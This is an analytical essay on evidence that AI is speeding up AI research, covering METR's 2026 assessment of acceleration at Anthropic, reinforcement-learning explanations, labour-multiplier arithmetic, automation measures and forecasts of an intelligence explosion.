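Bostrom gave reasons to expect the difficulty to stay low. For example, a machine could quickly learn more by reading the whole Library of Congress, or think faster on better hardware. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long enough. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent.

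The best reply is that diminishing returns are compatible with an explosion. In the model above, each doubling takes more research than the last whatever the value of r, but progress still accelerates if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples of falling research productivity, has an r of about 5. If chips had designed their own successors, and doubling their density had doubled the research they did, progress would have sped up enormously before physical limits stopped it.

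This reply also doesn't require a measure of intelligence, since r depends only on research input and software efficiency. Chess ratings look linear partly because of their scale, on which each additional 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor.

Thorstad is more convincing when he argues that evidence about one period can't show that growth will continue through many more doublings. Any estimate of r comes from a few years of research by people, and r could fall long before software became 1,000 times as efficient. He therefore has a good case against the outcome he set out to dispute, a machine as far above us as we are above mice. His argument is weaker against a shorter burst of growth, since even his tenfold limit would fit a decade of AI research into a year.

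### Anthropic's faster year

The most direct test of premise 5 so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's staffing, training compute, employee surveys and test results, including those for unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

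Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

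The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's relatively slow progress in earlier years could have made the later change look larger. Tuning models to the benchmarks could have had the same effect.

Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says one could argue from public models alone that scores jumped at Mythos with no change in slope, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. dprkay replotted the data in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits well. The post suggests that the speed-up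 was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached 2-fold only recently. There are too few models, and the margins of error are too wide, to determine the exact shape. Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but a doubling is less certain.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra pace, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

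Outsiders can't check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role, and METR said it had no decisive evidence. The models had not yet carried out any major, high-impact training task on their own.

The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for forecasts. The policy sets a threshold that is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already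 have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review and saw only the redacted version.

### The same speed-up a year later

nostalgebraist thinks that reinforcement learning could explain Anthropic's acceleration just as well. The industry-wide speed-up of 2024 was really OpenAI's, and Anthropic's scores showed no break until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled too.

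Nobody credits AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the coding agents of the time weren't good enough. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused it, the simplest explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that the company adopted the same method later. Each company has doubled its pace once. The industry as a whole hasn't doubled its pace twice, which would have made progress four times as fast as before 2024.

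METR's finding about training compute is consistent with this, because a company can shift computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. The two accounts also overlap, since METR thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. They differ mainly over what has kept progress fast in 2026.

Several kinds of data could help distinguish them, and the most useful would be a monthly record of how much computing Anthropic has used for reinforcement learning. A steep rise just before the change of slope would support nostalgebraist's view. METR saw figures of this kind, but the public version of its report doesn't contain enough detail for others to judge.

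If AI is speeding up research in general, pretraining loss should also be falling faster, and Kaplan notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, which is weak evidence that reinforcement learning isn't the whole explanation. Cotra and Denain found a much sharper speedup at OpenAI, but it is harder to interpret because the company may have been catching up after a stall.

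OpenAI's test scores are a useful comparison because the company already had its speed-up from reinforcement learning in 2024. If AI assistance is now doubling the pace of research, its scores should show a second speed-up. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, a rate of about 18 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 14. A second speed-up as large as the first would have raised the rate to about 28. Each score has a margin of error of two to four points, so the difference between 14 and 18 could be chance.

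The next year or two may provide better evidence. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that the share may be unable to double again. If so, an acceleration that depended on raising that share should fade, while one that depends on AI systems doing research should last and perhaps grow as the models improve. For now, nostalgebraist's account has the advantage of explaining the timing at both companies with a single cause, while METR's account draws on evidence that its critics haven't seen.

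### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra explains. AI improves partly because researchers find better algorithms and partly because companies use more training compute, and faster research doesn't add chips. To double overall progress, algorithms might therefore have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes compute as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup.

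With training compute growing 5-fold a year and algorithms improving 3-fold, the overall pace relative to normal is

(ln 5 + √u × ln 3) / (ln 5 + ln 3),

where u is the factor by which AI multiplies research labour. This assumes that the capability index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute.

| Labour multiplied by | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 times normal |
| 4 | 1.4 times normal |
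| 8 | 1.7 times normal |
| 12 | 2.0 times normal |

Cotra estimates a boost of 4 to 9 times, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She puts the current boost at perhaps 10 times, as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed.

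Some of Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as 12 in informal polls on the company's internal chat, which closely fits the calculation. METR gave these answers little weight because people had hardly thought about them. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's surveys and recommended larger samples and finer response options. Another reason for caution is that the developers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI even though it slowed them down.

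Measures of output don't settle whether AI is speeding up AI research either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) examined what the same figure would mean for researchers if the code were as good and as concise as before. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a fourfold productivity gain very unlikely if it means that AI is worth as much as having staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

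If the cautious estimates of 2 to 4 are right, AI would raise the overall pace to between 1.2 and 1.4 times normal. That is close to METR's result with other companies' models included, but well short of 1.9. According to the table, AI would have to multiply labour by about 8 to cause 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration. Researchers may have gained much more than the cautious estimates allow, other causes may explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the calculation may give computing too much weight. If labour counted for more than half, a smaller boost would be enough.

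### Counting the work AI does

Capability indices measure only the result of all this research, so a change in an index's slope always has several possible causes. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would more directly track the automation of research and its effects on safety and oversight. They argue that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

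Some of the measures are easy to collect. A company could count its researchers, record how they divide their time, and report how much computing goes to each activity. It could also publish the capital share of its research spending, which is the part spent on things such as computing instead of people. If AI is replacing researchers, that share should rise, although it would also rise if the company trained larger models. Randomised trials with and without AI would isolate its effect best, but they take far more effort, and METR's experience suggests that many researchers would refuse to work without AI. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because none is reliable alone.

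OpenAI has released some figures of this kind. In another LessWrong post, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools grew about tenfold from July to November. Code per contributor also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusions about Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's.

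A flat number of experiments is what we would expect if chips were the bottleneck. It isn't proof, because AI may help researchers choose better experiments or run larger ones. But it does show why tokens and lines of code are poor measures of research, since both can grow tenfold while the number of ideas tested stays the same.

The cost of AI assistance could become a limit too. dprkay reads another OpenAI graph as showing that its 90th-percentile user spent $7,500 a day on AI by mid-August, double the amount five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, that comes to almost $1.9 million. This figure probably uses list prices, and OpenAI's real costs may be a tenth as high. Even then, spending could double only a few more times before it became hard to justify.

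The length of the tasks that researchers successfully delegate may be the most useful measure, because it reflects real work. Naam finds that on this measure OpenAI's models improved much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last parts of the job are no harder to automate than the first. By Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks, if people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could become at most ten times faster.

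### Forecasts in November 2026

METR's report changed many forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Cotra calls the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds only if each gain in AI research outweighs the difficulty it creates, as in the table's rows where r is above 1. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether r is above 1.

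Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in the same month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

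In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work by Erdil and Barnett for the argument that a shortage of computing power could hold back automated research.

These forecasts differ partly because testing an idea takes more time and computing power in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, so an AI can make thousands of failed attempts. Testing whether a new training method works at full scale may occupy a data centre for weeks. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, AI research will be more like mathematics in this respect, and Patel's dates will become more plausible. Otherwise, even a very large number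 of excellent AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips.
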